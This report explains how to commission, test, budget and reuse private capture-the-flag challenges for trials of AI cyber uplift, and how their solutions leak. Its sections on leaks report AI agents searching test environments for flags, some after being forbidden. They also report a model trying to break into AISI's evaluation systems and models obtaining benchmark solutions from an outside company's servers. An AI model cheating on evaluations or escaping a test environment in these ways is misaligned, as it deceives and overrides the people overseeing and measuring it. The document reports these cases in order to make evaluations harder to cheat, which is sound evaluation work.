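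Buyers of private challenges differ in how much they specify. XBOW, a company that sells an automated penetration tester, commissioned 104 web challenges from security firms. Waisman (2024) says in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that the company gave the firms only a list of flaw types to cover. This kept XBOW's habits out of the designs but let the firms largely set the difficulty. A trial for novices probably needs a tighter brief, such as "a web challenge with two linked flaws that a second-year student could solve in 90 minutes".

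The specification shouldn't ask for challenges that are hard for AI. Contest authors are under pressure to write those, and Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes some techniques, such as using badly documented software or documentation that contradicts the source code. A trial built from such challenges would measure uplift where AI helps least.

Somebody other than the author should search for similar public challenges before anyone writes code. METR asked for tasks whose solutions had never been public and weren't especially close to anything in the training data. The searcher should look for the technique and the software rather than paste the draft text into a search engine or chatbot that might store it. A second search is worthwhile when the challenge is finished, because designs change during development.

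Hack The Box advises people who build vulnerable machines for its platform to use technology they know well, because otherwise they will probably leave in an unintended flaw. They should also supply a walkthrough, a script that solves the challenge automatically, and a long random flag. METR told its authors to turn off ChatGPT's history and to check that their coding assistants weren't training on their work.

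Someone who knows only what a participant will know then tests the challenge. METR required at least one such test for each task and expected testing to take a substantial fraction of the total labour. Its testers looked for ambiguous instructions, missing files and accidental shortcuts. They also logged their progress about every half hour, which helped METR judge difficulty.

XBOW gave five professional penetration testers 40 hours each to solve as many of its 104 challenges as they could. The most senior solved 85%, the next 59%, and all five together 87.5%, or 91 challenges. The other 13 may have been very hard or broken. Running the challenge author's solution script against the copy that participants will attack can show which.

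A tester who finds one way to the flag will usually stop there, so a second person should read the source code and try to get the flag without using the intended flaw. The team needs to fix any shortcut before the first session. Contest organisers who discover one too late sometimes release a corrected "revenge" version beside the original. *During the CTF*, a guide from OtterSec, a security company that makes contest software, warns that players can compare the two versions to find the unintended solution. In a trial, a late correction would also give early and late participants different challenges.

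Each participant should then get a separate copy of the challenge. OtterSec notes that on a shared server, one solver may be able to change the program or leave a backdoor that later players run into. A trial participant could then end up with another player's solution, even to an unpublished challenge.

The confidentiality agreement is the last step, but the team should settle its terms before the author starts. A research team needs the author to promise not to publish the challenge, enter it in a contest or sell a near-copy. It also needs a list of everyone who has seen the challenge, including the testers. Standard contracts for challenge authors serve a different purpose. Hack The Box's *Content Submission Terms and Conditions* lets the company decide whether to publish an accepted challenge and requires the author to waive moral rights, such as the right to be credited.

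Authors may want extra pay for keeping a challenge private, because publication is part of their reward. Hack The Box tells creators that having their name on its website can attract employers. In an online discussion of METR's task bounty, Beth Barnes of METR asked one author how much they would want for documenting a task and agreeing to "not publish it anywhere it might make it into training data". A team could lower the price by letting the author publish after an agreed date, once the team has finished with the challenge.

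All of this takes months as well as money. Hack The Box allows up to two months to decide on a submitted challenge and another two or three before release. It also says submissions can wait from a few weeks to many months for testing. Much of that delay comes from the queue at a busy platform, but a research team will also go through rounds of rejecting and fixing challenges.

### The private sets at Google DeepMind and Irregular

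Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe 50 new challenges that Google DeepMind developed with outside organisations. The designers avoided public challenges because a model might have trained on them, and worked from basic security principles rather than adapting contest puzzles. They chose which skills to test after studying more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and asking which stages of an attack require the most time, effort or expertise from people.

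The set covers three kinds of work: finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection, and attacking simulated networks. Each exploitation challenge involves a single service, machine, protocol or application, which leaves fewer ways around the intended flaw, such as logging in with stolen credentials. Experts assigned the difficulty levels, partly by comparing the challenges with public tasks.

| Level | What it requires | Solved by Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental |
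|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple orders | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common, poorly hidden flaw in a new setting | 6 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining flaws | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several different insights and a difficult implementation | 0 of 12 |

These results are from early 2025 and later models would do much better, so the design is more useful here than the scores. Only 32 of the 50 challenges are separate designs. The other 18 are variants of them, presumably because a variant is cheaper to make than a new challenge.

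Irregular has a private suite of "Atomic Tasks", each testing one basic skill, such as cryptographic analysis or exploiting a compiled program. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives the same reason for avoiding public challenges. Experts write the tasks to avoid overlap with public sets, and Irregular keeps the designs secret and releases only aggregate results.

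Irregular reports that models scored close to zero on its hardest tier until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late that autumn. If the tasks stayed private, memorised write-ups probably don't explain the increase. But the increase doesn't measure progress in the models alone, because Irregular also changed the software around them and averaged the scores of whichever leading models were available at the time.

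### What secrecy makes harder to check

Outsiders can't inspect a private challenge for bad design, unintended shortcuts or resemblance to something public. In the DeepMind results, for example, Rodriguez and colleagues report no solves on hard challenges, but they also list a hard evasion challenge as successful, with a 10% success rate. If the benchmark were public, a reader could rerun that challenge to see which is right.

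Researchers can reduce this problem without releasing the whole set by publishing the testing procedure and a sample challenge, or by letting an independent expert inspect everything under a confidentiality agreement. Irregular said it would disclose the full workings of one task. XBOW released all 104 challenges after its experiment, so anyone can now check them, but they are no longer private. The release included a canary string, a marker that lets developers filter the files out of training data.

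A private set can also make results easier to compare if several developers use the same one. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both use its suite. Trial teams that each commission a dozen challenges get this benefit only if they share them.

Another objection is that authors reuse familiar tricks. Include Security says that easier contest challenges are likely to be minor variations of earlier ones, and paid authors probably have the same habits. Hack The Box's sensible advice to stick to familiar technology may make this worse. XBOW's claim that its solutions were "guaranteed not to be in the training set of any AI model" therefore holds at most for the exact solutions, since the firms may well have used tricks that older write-ups explain.

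As with recent contest challenges, a commissioned challenge can reuse a general technique, but a copied home-made cipher would be a leak. The search for similar challenges should catch a copied cipher, and hiring several authors limits how much one person's habits can affect the result.

A challenge's difficulty is also harder to establish when nobody else has attempted it. OtterSec's *Challenge Design* notes that many contests leave out difficulty ratings because they are so subjective. Researchers can at least count how many teams solved a public challenge.

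That advantage is shrinking, however. Include Security reports that at the 2026 BSidesSF contest, 16 teams solved every challenge, no challenge had fewer than 25 solves, and the top ten teams had fully automated their work. Paid testers working without AI better show what people can do alone. XBOW's five testers had 200 hours between them, which is about two hours per challenge and would cost $20,000 at $100 an hour. But they could skip challenges, so a low solve count might only mean that few tried.

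No test can establish how hard a challenge will be for next year's AI. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026), an OtterSec author complains that people spend months on a novel challenge, only for a model released the day before the contest to solve it on the first attempt. For organisers who want next year's contest to be meaningful, Macaulay and colleagues consider the most important trend to be the steady growth in the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete. In an uplift trial, solving such a challenge still counts as genuine because the challenge is new. But if the AI arm solves everything, the researchers can't tell a good model from a better one.

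### Three ways to alter a public challenge

The smallest change is to replace the flag, the names and the task text. Night Ferry might become Coat Check, in which visitors hand in coats and the manager's coat has tag number 1. A memorised flag no longer works, and the solver has no obvious reason to search for "Night Ferry". But the solution is still to change a number in the address to 1, so anyone who remembers the old method can finish in a minute.

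A larger change is to rewrite the code and keep the flaw. The new site could be in another programming language and send the tag number in a hidden form field instead of in the web address. Commands copied from the old write-up would fail, but somebody who understood the write-up would only need to find the number's new location.

The largest change is to the flaw itself. The site could now block visitors from seeing other people's coats, but identify each visitor by a name stored in their browser. The old method fails, and the solver has to notice that visitors can edit that name. This is close to writing a new challenge, and the author has to test it like one.

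| Change | What it defeats | What still helps |
|---|---|---|
| New flag, names and text | Submitting the old flag, searching by name | The old method and any code in the write-up |
| Rewritten code, same flaw | Running copied commands, searching for lines of code | The idea behind the solution |
| Changed flaw | Following the old method | General technique, or comparing the new version with the original |

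A tester should follow the old write-up on the altered challenge to see how much of it still works. Old methods sometimes still work by accident, for example because the author added a new flaw without properly closing the earlier one.

OtterSec's warning about corrected challenges also applies here. If participants have the new code and can find the original online, comparing the two may reveal the changed flaw, so this kind of alteration is better suited to a trial without web access. Remembering the original could also mislead a model. One that recognises Night Ferry may keep trying ticket numbers, which would push the AI arm's solve rate below what it would be on a fresh challenge.

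### How altered code affected AI agents

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built a tool that makes many versions of one challenge without changing what the program does. They call each group of versions a family. The tool works on challenges written in Python and runs the known solution on every new version to confirm that it still succeeds.

They started with two challenges from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF and made 24 versions of each, counting the original. The changes included renaming everything in the code, inserting loops, conditions or functions that had no effect, and adding pointless comments. For some versions, they also used an obfuscation tool that encrypts the text inside a program and compresses the code. They then ran 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, five times on each version.

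| Version | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions together | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated, with or without other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

The fall from 98% to 56% probably doesn't measure the share of solves that depended on memory. In the logs, nearly 98% of failures happened because the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process, and only about 1% because it submitted wrong flags. With all four additions, the agents issued almost twice as many commands as on the originals, many of them to search through the clutter. In one failed run on an obfuscated challenge, a DeepSeek model recognised that the code was compressed but made a syntax error while unpacking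 it. By the time it had a working script, it had used most of its text allowance.

Renaming is a better test of memory because it adds hardly any work, and it lowered the agents' scores by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that they didn't depend on familiar names in these challenges, but it doesn't show much about harder ones. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately picked challenges that several 2025 models could already solve reliably, so the agents had little need to remember anything. Every version also kept the same underlying solution, so a remembered method would have worked on all of them.

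Three of the InterCode-CTF challenges stayed easy however the researchers changed the code, because the solver only has to run the supplied script. For challenges like these, only a new flag or a new task makes a difference.

Trial teams should be careful about adding clutter to a challenge. Everyone has more to read, but a person without AI may lose more time than one whose AI can search the file, so the measured uplift could rise even if nobody remembered the original. To separate this effect from that of memorisation, the team could make the same changes to a few fresh challenges and measure how far solve rates fall. Rewriting the code cleanly, at about its original length, avoids most of the problem.

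### What authors charge

Published fees for challenges are surprisingly low. Hack The Box's *New Challenge Submission Process* (2021) offered up to $150 for a very easy challenge, $400 for a medium one and $650 for the hardest level, "insane". These maximums include a bonus for good player ratings. The company's guide for creators lists $200 to $250 for a whole vulnerable machine at the easy end and $800 to $1,000 at the hardest level. *Challenge Creation*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, offered 1,000 Singapore dollars (roughly US$750) for each challenge the agency selected for a contest.

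These fees don't cover the full cost. An author who spent 60 hours on an insane challenge would earn less than $11 an hour, and the platform's own staff do the reviewing and final testing. Many authors presumably write for enjoyment or reputation as well. Researchers who want secrecy, documentation and a delivery date would probably have to pay more.

METR's bounty is a closer comparison. In early 2024 it offered $200 for a good task specification and, for a finished task, three times the cost of paying a person to complete it. A task that would take an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour had a base price of $3,000. A bonus of perhaps 50% could bring this to $4,500 if the task was valuable in other ways and unlikely to be memorised. METR has since paused the programme indefinitely.

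That formula suits long tasks better than short ones. It gives only $300 for a challenge that takes an hour to solve, although the author still has to package it, document it and find a tester.

Full exercises on simulated networks are at the other extreme. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed up to 30 person-months to create two attack paths for a three-day Singaporean cyber defence exercise. Each path was a planned series of break-ins across the network. At an assumed 160 hours a month and $100 an hour, that is up to $480,000. Few uplift trials need anything so elaborate, but the figure shows why researchers shouldn't budget for a multi-machine scenario as they would for a CTF challenge.

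### Writing challenges with AI

Tung and colleagues built AEGIS to automate this work, and they say it cut development from months to days. The system scans every machine in the exercise network, searches the web for published exploits that fit the software, tries each one, and chains the successful ones together. Human defenders faced both AI-generated and human-written scenarios without knowing which was which. In 75 usable questionnaires, they rated the two equivalent for learning, engagement, believability and challenge.

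The saving is impressive but may not carry over to private challenges. AEGIS is fast partly because it looks up published exploits, which the author of a fresh challenge has to avoid. Its paths were also simpler, with three or four machines to break into, compared with 11 and 28 in the human-written ones. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have memorised some of the exploits. None of this is a serious drawback for a trial about known, unpatched flaws, but it is a good reason not to budget for "months to days" in a trial about new targets.

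AI can still do much of the routine work. Zhuo and colleagues used a language model to write set-up files for the 658 public challenges in CTF-Dojo, and 650 of the challenges ended up with stable environments. A model could also write the pages of a fictional company's website or the first draft of a walkthrough while a person designs the flaw.

If the model also designs the flaw, it's less clear whether the challenge is new to that model. Writing a challenge doesn't by itself change a model's weights, so a new conversation starts with no record of it. But the solution could still reach the model if the provider trains on the authoring conversation or if a chat product remembers earlier sessions, so the AI arm shouldn't use the account used to write the challenge. A model may also have reproduced an old challenge from its training data without the author noticing, which makes the search for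 similar challenges even more important.

A model may have an advantage on challenges it wrote, even if they are original. *Silencer* (2025) found that models generally did better on tests they had generated themselves. The average advantage on its scale was 0.103 for mathematical reasoning and 0.058 for language understanding. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found a similar bias in machine translation, where each model ranked itself higher than other models ranked it. Part of this bias came from models grading their own work, which checking for a flag avoids, but part came from the test material. Neither study involved hacking, so the size of the effect on CTF challenges is unknown.

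When a model writes the challenges, the obvious precaution is to use one from a different developer than the model in the AI arm. Having another model reword the challenge might also help, though *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* warns that the rewriter could add its own bias. Honarvar and colleagues note that researchers often build public challenge generators to train AI agents, so a new challenge from one may closely resemble a model's practice material.

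### A sample budget

There is no published figure for the full cost of a private challenge for an uplift trial, so the following budget assumes that each challenge takes 60 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour.

| Work on one challenge | Assumed hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and search for similar challenges | 6 | $600 |
| Writing the challenge, walkthrough and solution script | 26 | $2,600 |
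| Test solving by people who didn't write it | 14 | $1,400 |
| Finding and fixing unintended solutions | 6 | $600 |
| Deployment and documentation | 8 | $800 |
| Total | 60 | $6,000 |

Twelve challenges at $6,000 each cost $72,000. At METR's base rate, $6,000 is the payment for a challenge that takes a person 20 hours to solve, so the figure may be too high for short challenges. But it excludes any payment for secrecy and makes no allowance for failures. If testing eliminates one challenge in four, the team must commission 16 to get 12, which raises the total to $96,000.

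If AI halves the time for writing and deployment, the work falls to 43 hours per challenge, and twelve challenges cost $51,600. The saving is limited because people still do the test solving. An AI agent can help look for unintended solutions, but its solo attempts show little about how hard an unaided novice will find the challenge.

The cheaper methods need assumptions of their own. The hours below include testing.

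| Method | Assumed hours per challenge | Cost of twelve | Number for $72,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting public challenges newer than the model's cutoff | 5 | $6,000 | 144 |
| New flag, names and text | 5 | $6,000 | 144 |
| Rewritten code, same flaw | 15 | $18,000 | 48 |
| Changed flaw | 35 | $42,000 | 20 |
| Commissioned | 60 | $72,000 | 12 |

For the same money, selecting recent challenges protects against recall much better than giving older ones new flags and names. A team can also do both, which makes any published write-ups harder to find. Entering a live contest, as Lee and colleagues did with their agents, also avoids the cost of writing challenges but brings the scheduling and consent problems described earlier.

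### What a smaller set does to precision

A team that commissions challenges will usually have fewer of them, and this makes the measured uplift less precise. AI helps a great deal on some challenges and hardly at all on others, so the average over a small set depends heavily on which challenges happen to be in it. If d is the standard deviation of the uplift from one challenge to another and k is the number of challenges, the standard error from this source is

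d ÷ √k.

More participants don't reduce it. Suppose the measured uplift is 15 percentage points and d is 20 points, which is an assumption.

| Challenges | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2 points | −1 to 31 points |
| 12 | 5.8 points | 4 to 26 points |
| 24 | 4.1 points | 7 to 23 points |
| 48 | 2.9 points | 9 to 21 points |

The real intervals would be wider because participants also differ from one another. Most readers want to know about uplift on other challenges of the same kind, so the intervals matter to them. Someone interested only in these twelve challenges can ignore the error that comes from sampling challenges.

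A variant of an existing challenge adds less information than a new challenge. If the uplift on each of DeepMind's 18 variants were the same as on its parent design, the 50 challenges would be no more informative than 32 separate ones. For the same reason, a trial team that makes four versions of each of 12 challenges learns less than it would from 48 separate ones.

For $72,000, the team can have either 12 commissioned challenges or 48 public ones with rewritten code. The larger set doesn't add to each participant's work, since each person can attempt a different 12. It also halves the standard error, from 5.8 points to 2.9. But the model may still have memorised the methods for solving some of the altered challenges, and the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the set grows.

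The two options have the same typical error when the bias equals a quarter of d, which is 5 points in the running example. The AI arm in that example solves 35% of fresh challenges. If only the AI arm benefits from remembered methods, the measured uplift rises by 5 points when such methods are available for about 8% of the altered challenges. The 48 altered challenges give the better estimate below that level, and the 12 commissioned ones give the better estimate above it.

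The team won't know which side of 8% it is on. The interval around the altered set's result will look narrow either way, because it doesn't include the bias. The team could split the money between six commissioned challenges and 24 altered ones, then compare the uplift on each set. With d at 20 points, though, the difference between the two uplifts would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the team could detect a very large bias but not one of 5 points.

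## Reusing a task set without leaking its solutions

The twelve commissioned challenges in the sample budget cost $72,000, so a research team will probably want to reuse them. Using the same challenges in a later trial also lets the team measure how much difference a year of AI progress has made. But the comparison is only sound if the solutions are still secret, and every use could leak them.

### RAND's re-run of its trial challenges

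RAND's human trial ended in January 2026. In a follow-up published that June, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for the whole set were less than $20. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. A person stepped in only when a process hung.

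People had found the same challenges much harder. They had up to eight hours, and half of them could use leading chatbots from 2025, yet almost nobody finished the harder challenges. If RAND had written new challenges for the agents, nobody could have told whether the agents were more capable or the challenges were easier. Reusing the challenges ruled out the second explanation, but it didn't isolate progress in the models, because RAND also replaced a person using a chatbot with an agent working almost alone. Running Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in the human trial, as an agent on the same set would help separate the two changes.

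Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use another model's earlier progress, which saved it time and money. They treat this as a warning about real attacks, since an intruder could build on a break-in that the victim never fully cleaned up. That is reasonable, but in a comparison over time the reused progress is a leak, because it gave the later model an easier task than the human participants had.

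Before trusting a comparison like this one, a reader needs to know:

- whether every attempt started on a freshly reset machine
- whether the agent had web access, and whether anyone had posted about the challenges
- whether the model's training data could include conversations from the first trial
- whether the software, the scoring and the hints were the same both times.

Memorised solutions probably explain little of RAND's result. Nearly all participants failed the harder challenges, so their conversations with the chatbots can't have contained many complete solutions, and only a few months separated the two studies. Progress left on the machines is harder to dismiss because the researchers saw it happen. Repeating every run on clean machines would cost under $20 for the set and show how much that progress mattered.

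An old model is useful as a control because its weights don't change. If it now solves many challenges it failed in the first round, the likely cause is a leak in the environment or on the web, or some other change in the setup. Retesting the old model doesn't show whether a newer one has memorised solutions.

### How a private set gets out

Keeping a task set private mainly stops models from training on it. *Benchmark Contamination* argues that solutions can still leak in several other ways, and that researchers have to check every run for answers picked up during the test, because no benchmark's author can rule them out in advance. A trial with people adds more ways for solutions to leak.

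| Route | Precaution | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants talk or post | A confidentiality agreement with an end date, and no copies of the files to take home | A flag or a distinctive line of code appears online |
| A later cohort meets an earlier one | Short recruitment periods, separate recruiting grounds, and different challenges for each cohort | The control arm gets better or faster from one cohort to the next |
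| An AI provider stores prompts and trains on them | Accounts supplied by the team, with training off and a written limit on storage | A newer model from that provider knows incidental details of a challenge |
| Researchers publish the tasks with the paper | One sample challenge in the paper, and the rest held back until retirement | Task files or solution scripts turn up in a public repository |
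| The solution stays in the test environment | A clean machine for each participant, and a search for the flag beforehand | A trace shows a flag coming from a file that has nothing to do with the intended flaw |

An end date makes the confidentiality agreement easier to keep. People who have finally solved a hard challenge want to tell others about it, and waiting until 2028 is easier to accept than never being allowed to.

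The control arm gives a rough check on talk between cohorts. Its members have no AI, so if recruitment hasn't changed, their solve rate should stay about the same. The check would miss a few friends comparing notes, because with 400 independent attempts per cohort and a solve rate of 20%, the standard error of the difference between two cohorts is almost 3 percentage points.

Stored prompts are a particular problem for uplift trials because participants in the AI arm are supposed to paste task text, code and error messages into the AI system. Those who use their own accounts may have agreed to let the provider train on their conversations. Turning training off doesn't necessarily stop the provider from keeping the conversations, and requests for help with hacking are likely to trigger a misuse review. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI access had a model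 refuse a request.

Researchers can also leak solutions when they analyse the results. Kouremetis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the full transcripts of their 1,518 runs to look for cheating. This did no harm with Cybench, whose solutions were already public. With a private set, the same procedure would send the provider a complete record of every successful solution. Using a model that runs on the team's own computers avoids this, though it may be somewhat worse at detecting cheating.

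### Solutions left in the test environment

Testing software needs the correct flag to mark a submission, so the flag is always stored somewhere. Besides the configuration file that exposed a Cybench solution to agents, CAISI mentions solutions that leaked through a project's editing history or files left over from building the task. Marking submissions on a separate machine removes the need to keep the flag in these places, but the target must still hold a flag for solvers to capture.

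Lee and colleagues found a much larger leak. Their agent installed the public Python package "nyuctf" to get one flag, but the package gave access to every flag in NYU CTF Bench. A team with a private task set can create the same problem by installing its own testing package, answers included, on the trial machines.

Telling agents to leave such files alone doesn't reliably work. Under the strictest instructions tested by Kouremetis and colleagues, the number of runs in which agents looked for solutions on the web fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which they searched the test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the environment only after the researchers had forbidden it. The rise could be chance, because each model attempted each challenge only once under each instruction.

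AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, in some cases by probing the evaluation software for a solution. One challenge was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model working on it tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. In *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) report OpenAI's statement that models under test obtained a cyber benchmark's solutions from an outside company's servers in July 2026. *Benchmark Contamination* notes a dispute over whether the break-in reached the answers. It seems wise to keep the master copy of a private set on a machine with no connection to the test network.

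Before each use, somebody should log in with a participant's permissions and search the machine for the flag, including encoded forms. They should also run the solution script to confirm that the challenge can be solved, since an impossible one wastes participants' time and leaves an agent with only workarounds to try. After each use, the team should delete the machine and start the next participant on a new copy of a saved image, because cleaning up by hand can leave behind one participant's progress and help the next.

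Saved images also protect against faults in a challenge's setup. When Lee and colleagues returned to NYU CTF Bench, they found faults in 26 challenges, including nine with missing Docker files (the instructions for building the challenge's environment) and seven whose local setup was inconsistent. A repaired challenge may be easier or harder than the original, and in that case new results can't be fairly compared with earlier ones.

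### A different flag for each participant

If each participant's copy of a challenge has its own flag, a flag copied from someone else doesn't score, and it can be traced to the participant it came from. The scoring program can generate each flag by combining a secret with the participant's number and running the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a string that looks random. It can then recompute each person's flag without storing a list.

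In *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Burket, Chapman and colleagues describe how picoCTF tried giving teams different variants of the same challenge in 2014, when 3,185 teams of school students competed over 12 days. Ten of the 66 challenges had 100 variants each. Every variant had its own flag and sometimes a different encryption key or other detail. If a team submitted a flag from another team's variant, the researchers counted it as shared.

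Shared flags made up 0.84% of the 127,412 submissions, but most submissions were wrong, so correct solves are a better comparison. After removing repeat attempts, Burket and colleagues counted 530 cases of a team submitting a shared flag, compared with 16,604 correct solves. About 14% of teams tried at least one shared flag. In 68% of the cases, the team later solved its own variant. If all teams had had the same flag, the remaining 170 or so cases would have counted as solves, raising the total by about 1%.

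The effect was much larger than average on one hard challenge, Repeated XOR. Only 182 teams solved it, and 56 submitted somebody else's flag. Three-quarters of those 56 never solved their own variant, so a common flag would have added 42 false solves, an increase of 23%. The main leak was on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where a student had asked for help and the replies eventually included the flag. Another player posted solution videos on YouTube. Because the flags were unique, the organisers could usually identify the player responsible for a leak and ask them to take it down. They could also withdraw the leaked variant and move teams to a new one.

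Of the shared flags whose source the researchers could identify, 71% had probably come from another team at the same school. Some appeared within minutes and others days later. Anyone running a trial that recruits successive cohorts from one university should expect similar sharing, although paid adults under supervision may share less than teenagers in a classroom.

Flags should be long and random. The researchers found only three cases of sharing in an easy web challenge whose flag had 40 random characters, but 165 in a cipher challenge whose flags were the names of Disney songs. Students could pass on a song title by word of mouth. Some may also have guessed one, which makes the evidence of copying weaker.

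Variants can introduce faults. One of picoCTF's encryption keys was zero, which left the message unencrypted, so about one team in 100 could read the flag without decrypting anything. A marking error cut the last letter off some flags and affected roughly one variant in 13 before the organisers fixed it. Testing a handful of variants by hand had missed both faults. A trial team should run the solution script on every variant and give each variant to the same number of people in both arms, so that an easy variant doesn't favour either arm.

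Old flags can help detect leaked solutions in a reused task set. If a participant in the third cohort submits a flag issued to someone in the first, either a person passed it on or the AI system found or remembered it. The scoring page should show only that the flag is wrong, because people who know that flags differ between participants will pass on the method instead.

Unique flags don't stop people from using a shared method. Someone who learns that Night Ferry's captain has ticket number 1 can use that on any copy. Changing the flaw would help. In *AutoCTF*, Hulin, Davis and colleagues extended a system that automatically inserts bugs into programs so that it could generate new exploitable challenges, partly to make contests reusable. Burket and colleagues also built prototypes that changed the underlying problem, but kept them out of the contest because they couldn't ensure that all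 the variants were equally hard, which is a serious drawback for an uplift trial.

### Canary strings

A canary string keeps leaked files out of training data only if developers filter for it, but it can also reveal that the files got in. BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests, introduced the practice in 2022, and other benchmarks adopted it. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce canary strings, and Google has chosen not to filter on them. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not it has a canary, and called this the stronger method. That may well be true for public benchmarks, but Google can't search for the text of a private challenge it doesn't know about, so if one leaks, the canary may be the only thing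 a filter could catch.

A model's ability to recite a well-known canary string is weak evidence that it trained on the task set, because people quote those strings in blog posts and discussions. A private set needs a string that appears nowhere else. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses one string for both its public repository and its unpublished items. The reasoning is that if a model produces the string even though its developers never had access to the repository, the private items must have leaked. Outsiders can rarely establish what a developer's web crawler collected, so using two different strings would make it easier to tell whether the private items leaked.

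To catch imperfect copies, *AgentFairBench* slides a 28-character window along a model's output and scores each position as

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed ÷ length of the longer string).

Only the last six characters of the benchmark's canary look random. The other 22 are the benchmark's name and the word "canary", with hyphens. A model that guessed the readable part and made up the rest would score at least 22 ÷ 28, or about 0.79, without having seen the canary. The threshold has to be well above that, or the whole string should be random.

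The larger limitation is that the canary string is copied only with the file. A participant who writes a blog post in their own words won't include it, and a screenshot or a retyped prompt may leave it out too. A model's failure to produce the string is therefore poor evidence that the set is still private. Putting the string in the task text makes it more likely to be in what participants paste into an AI system, but may also reveal to the model that it is being tested.

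### How quickly a set wears out

Suppose each use of a set exposes each remaining fresh challenge with probability p. After n uses, the expected number of fresh challenges out of k is

k × (1 − p)^n.

If each use of a 12-challenge set has a 10% chance of leaking any given challenge's solution, an average of about 8 challenges (12 × 0.9⁴) will still be fresh after four uses. If leaks are independent, the chance that all 12 are still fresh is below 1%.

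The table applies this to the running example, in which people solve 20% of fresh challenges without AI and 35% with it, so the true uplift is 15 percentage points in every case.

| Earlier uses | Challenges still fresh, on average | Measured uplift if both arms get half of the leaked solutions | Measured uplift if only the AI arm gets half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 15 points | 15 points |
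| 1 | 10.8 | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |
| 2 | 9.7 | 13.6 points | 21.2 points |
| 4 | 7.9 | 12.4 points | 26.2 points |
| 8 | 5.2 | 10.7 points | 33.5 points |

If solutions spread through gossip, people in both arms hear them, and the AI seems to become less useful over time. The AI seems to become much more useful if the solutions enter a provider's training data. A reader who saw only the measured uplift would mistake either trend for a real change in AI.

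Nobody has measured p for an uplift trial, so 10% is an assumption. Burket and colleagues detected major public leaks of two of the ten picoCTF challenges that had variants, but nearly 10,000 students played that contest unsupervised for 12 days. A supervised trial with 80 adults should leak less, and an AI agent running on a sealed machine with a local model should leak almost nothing.

The formula also assumes that challenges leak independently. A participant usually leaks one challenge, but a researcher who uploads the wrong folder leaks all 12. If every leak exposed the whole set, the average after four uses would still be about 8 fresh challenges, but the team would have a 66% chance of having all 12 and a 34% chance of having none. Storing half of the challenges separately makes it less likely that the whole set leaks.

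The team should write its retirement rules before the first trial, when it has no results to protect. Reasonable ones would be:

- Retire a challenge at once if its solution appears online, or if a model gives details that it couldn't have worked out.
- Retire the whole set if the solution files get out.
- Retire every challenge after a fixed number of uses, even with no sign of a leak, because conversations leave no record.
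- Retire a challenge once nearly everyone in both arms solves it, since it can no longer show a difference.

If p is 10%, a team that wants at least 80% of its challenges to be fresh can use the same set for three trials. The fresh share is 81% at the start of the third trial and 73% at the start of the fourth.

Replacing a few challenges after each trial works better than replacing all of them at once. If the team retires the three oldest after every trial, no challenge is used more than four times, and about 10.3 of the 12 are fresh in any trial once the rotation is established. At $6,000 per challenge, this costs $18,000 a trial. Consecutive trials share nine challenges, and comparisons between them should use only those nine, because the new ones may be easier or harder.

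### When to publish the set

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes that the authors missed. CVE-Bench's developers released an update that closed loopholes that let models pass without exploiting the intended flaw, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes. CAISI's version of the benchmark combines some of the public tasks with private ones. A trial team could do the same, so that outsiders can check part of the set while the rest stays secret.

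How much publishing compromises a task set depends on what AI developers do with the material, which varies widely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether models would write out benchmark questions that weren't in their input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, along with the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. HumanEval is old and widely copied, so models might memorise less of a small set of hacking challenges. In *AICrypto*, the models of 2025 did no better on cryptography challenges whose official solutions were online than on others. But a trial team can't know which kind of developer will collect its files, so it has to treat a published set as exposed for every model trained afterwards.

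XBOW's commissioned set shows how quickly a claim of secrecy can go out of date. XBOW had said that nobody could find the solutions with a web search, but on 9 November 2024 it released all the challenges. In the announcement, Waisman asked developers not to train on the files, yet repeated that the challenges were new to AI models. That may have been true when XBOW ran its own test before the release, in which its system solved 85% of them, but it can't be assumed for a model trained in 2026. XBOW was right to test its system before letting others examine the challenges, but the release meant it could no longer repeat the test on later models with the solutions still secret.

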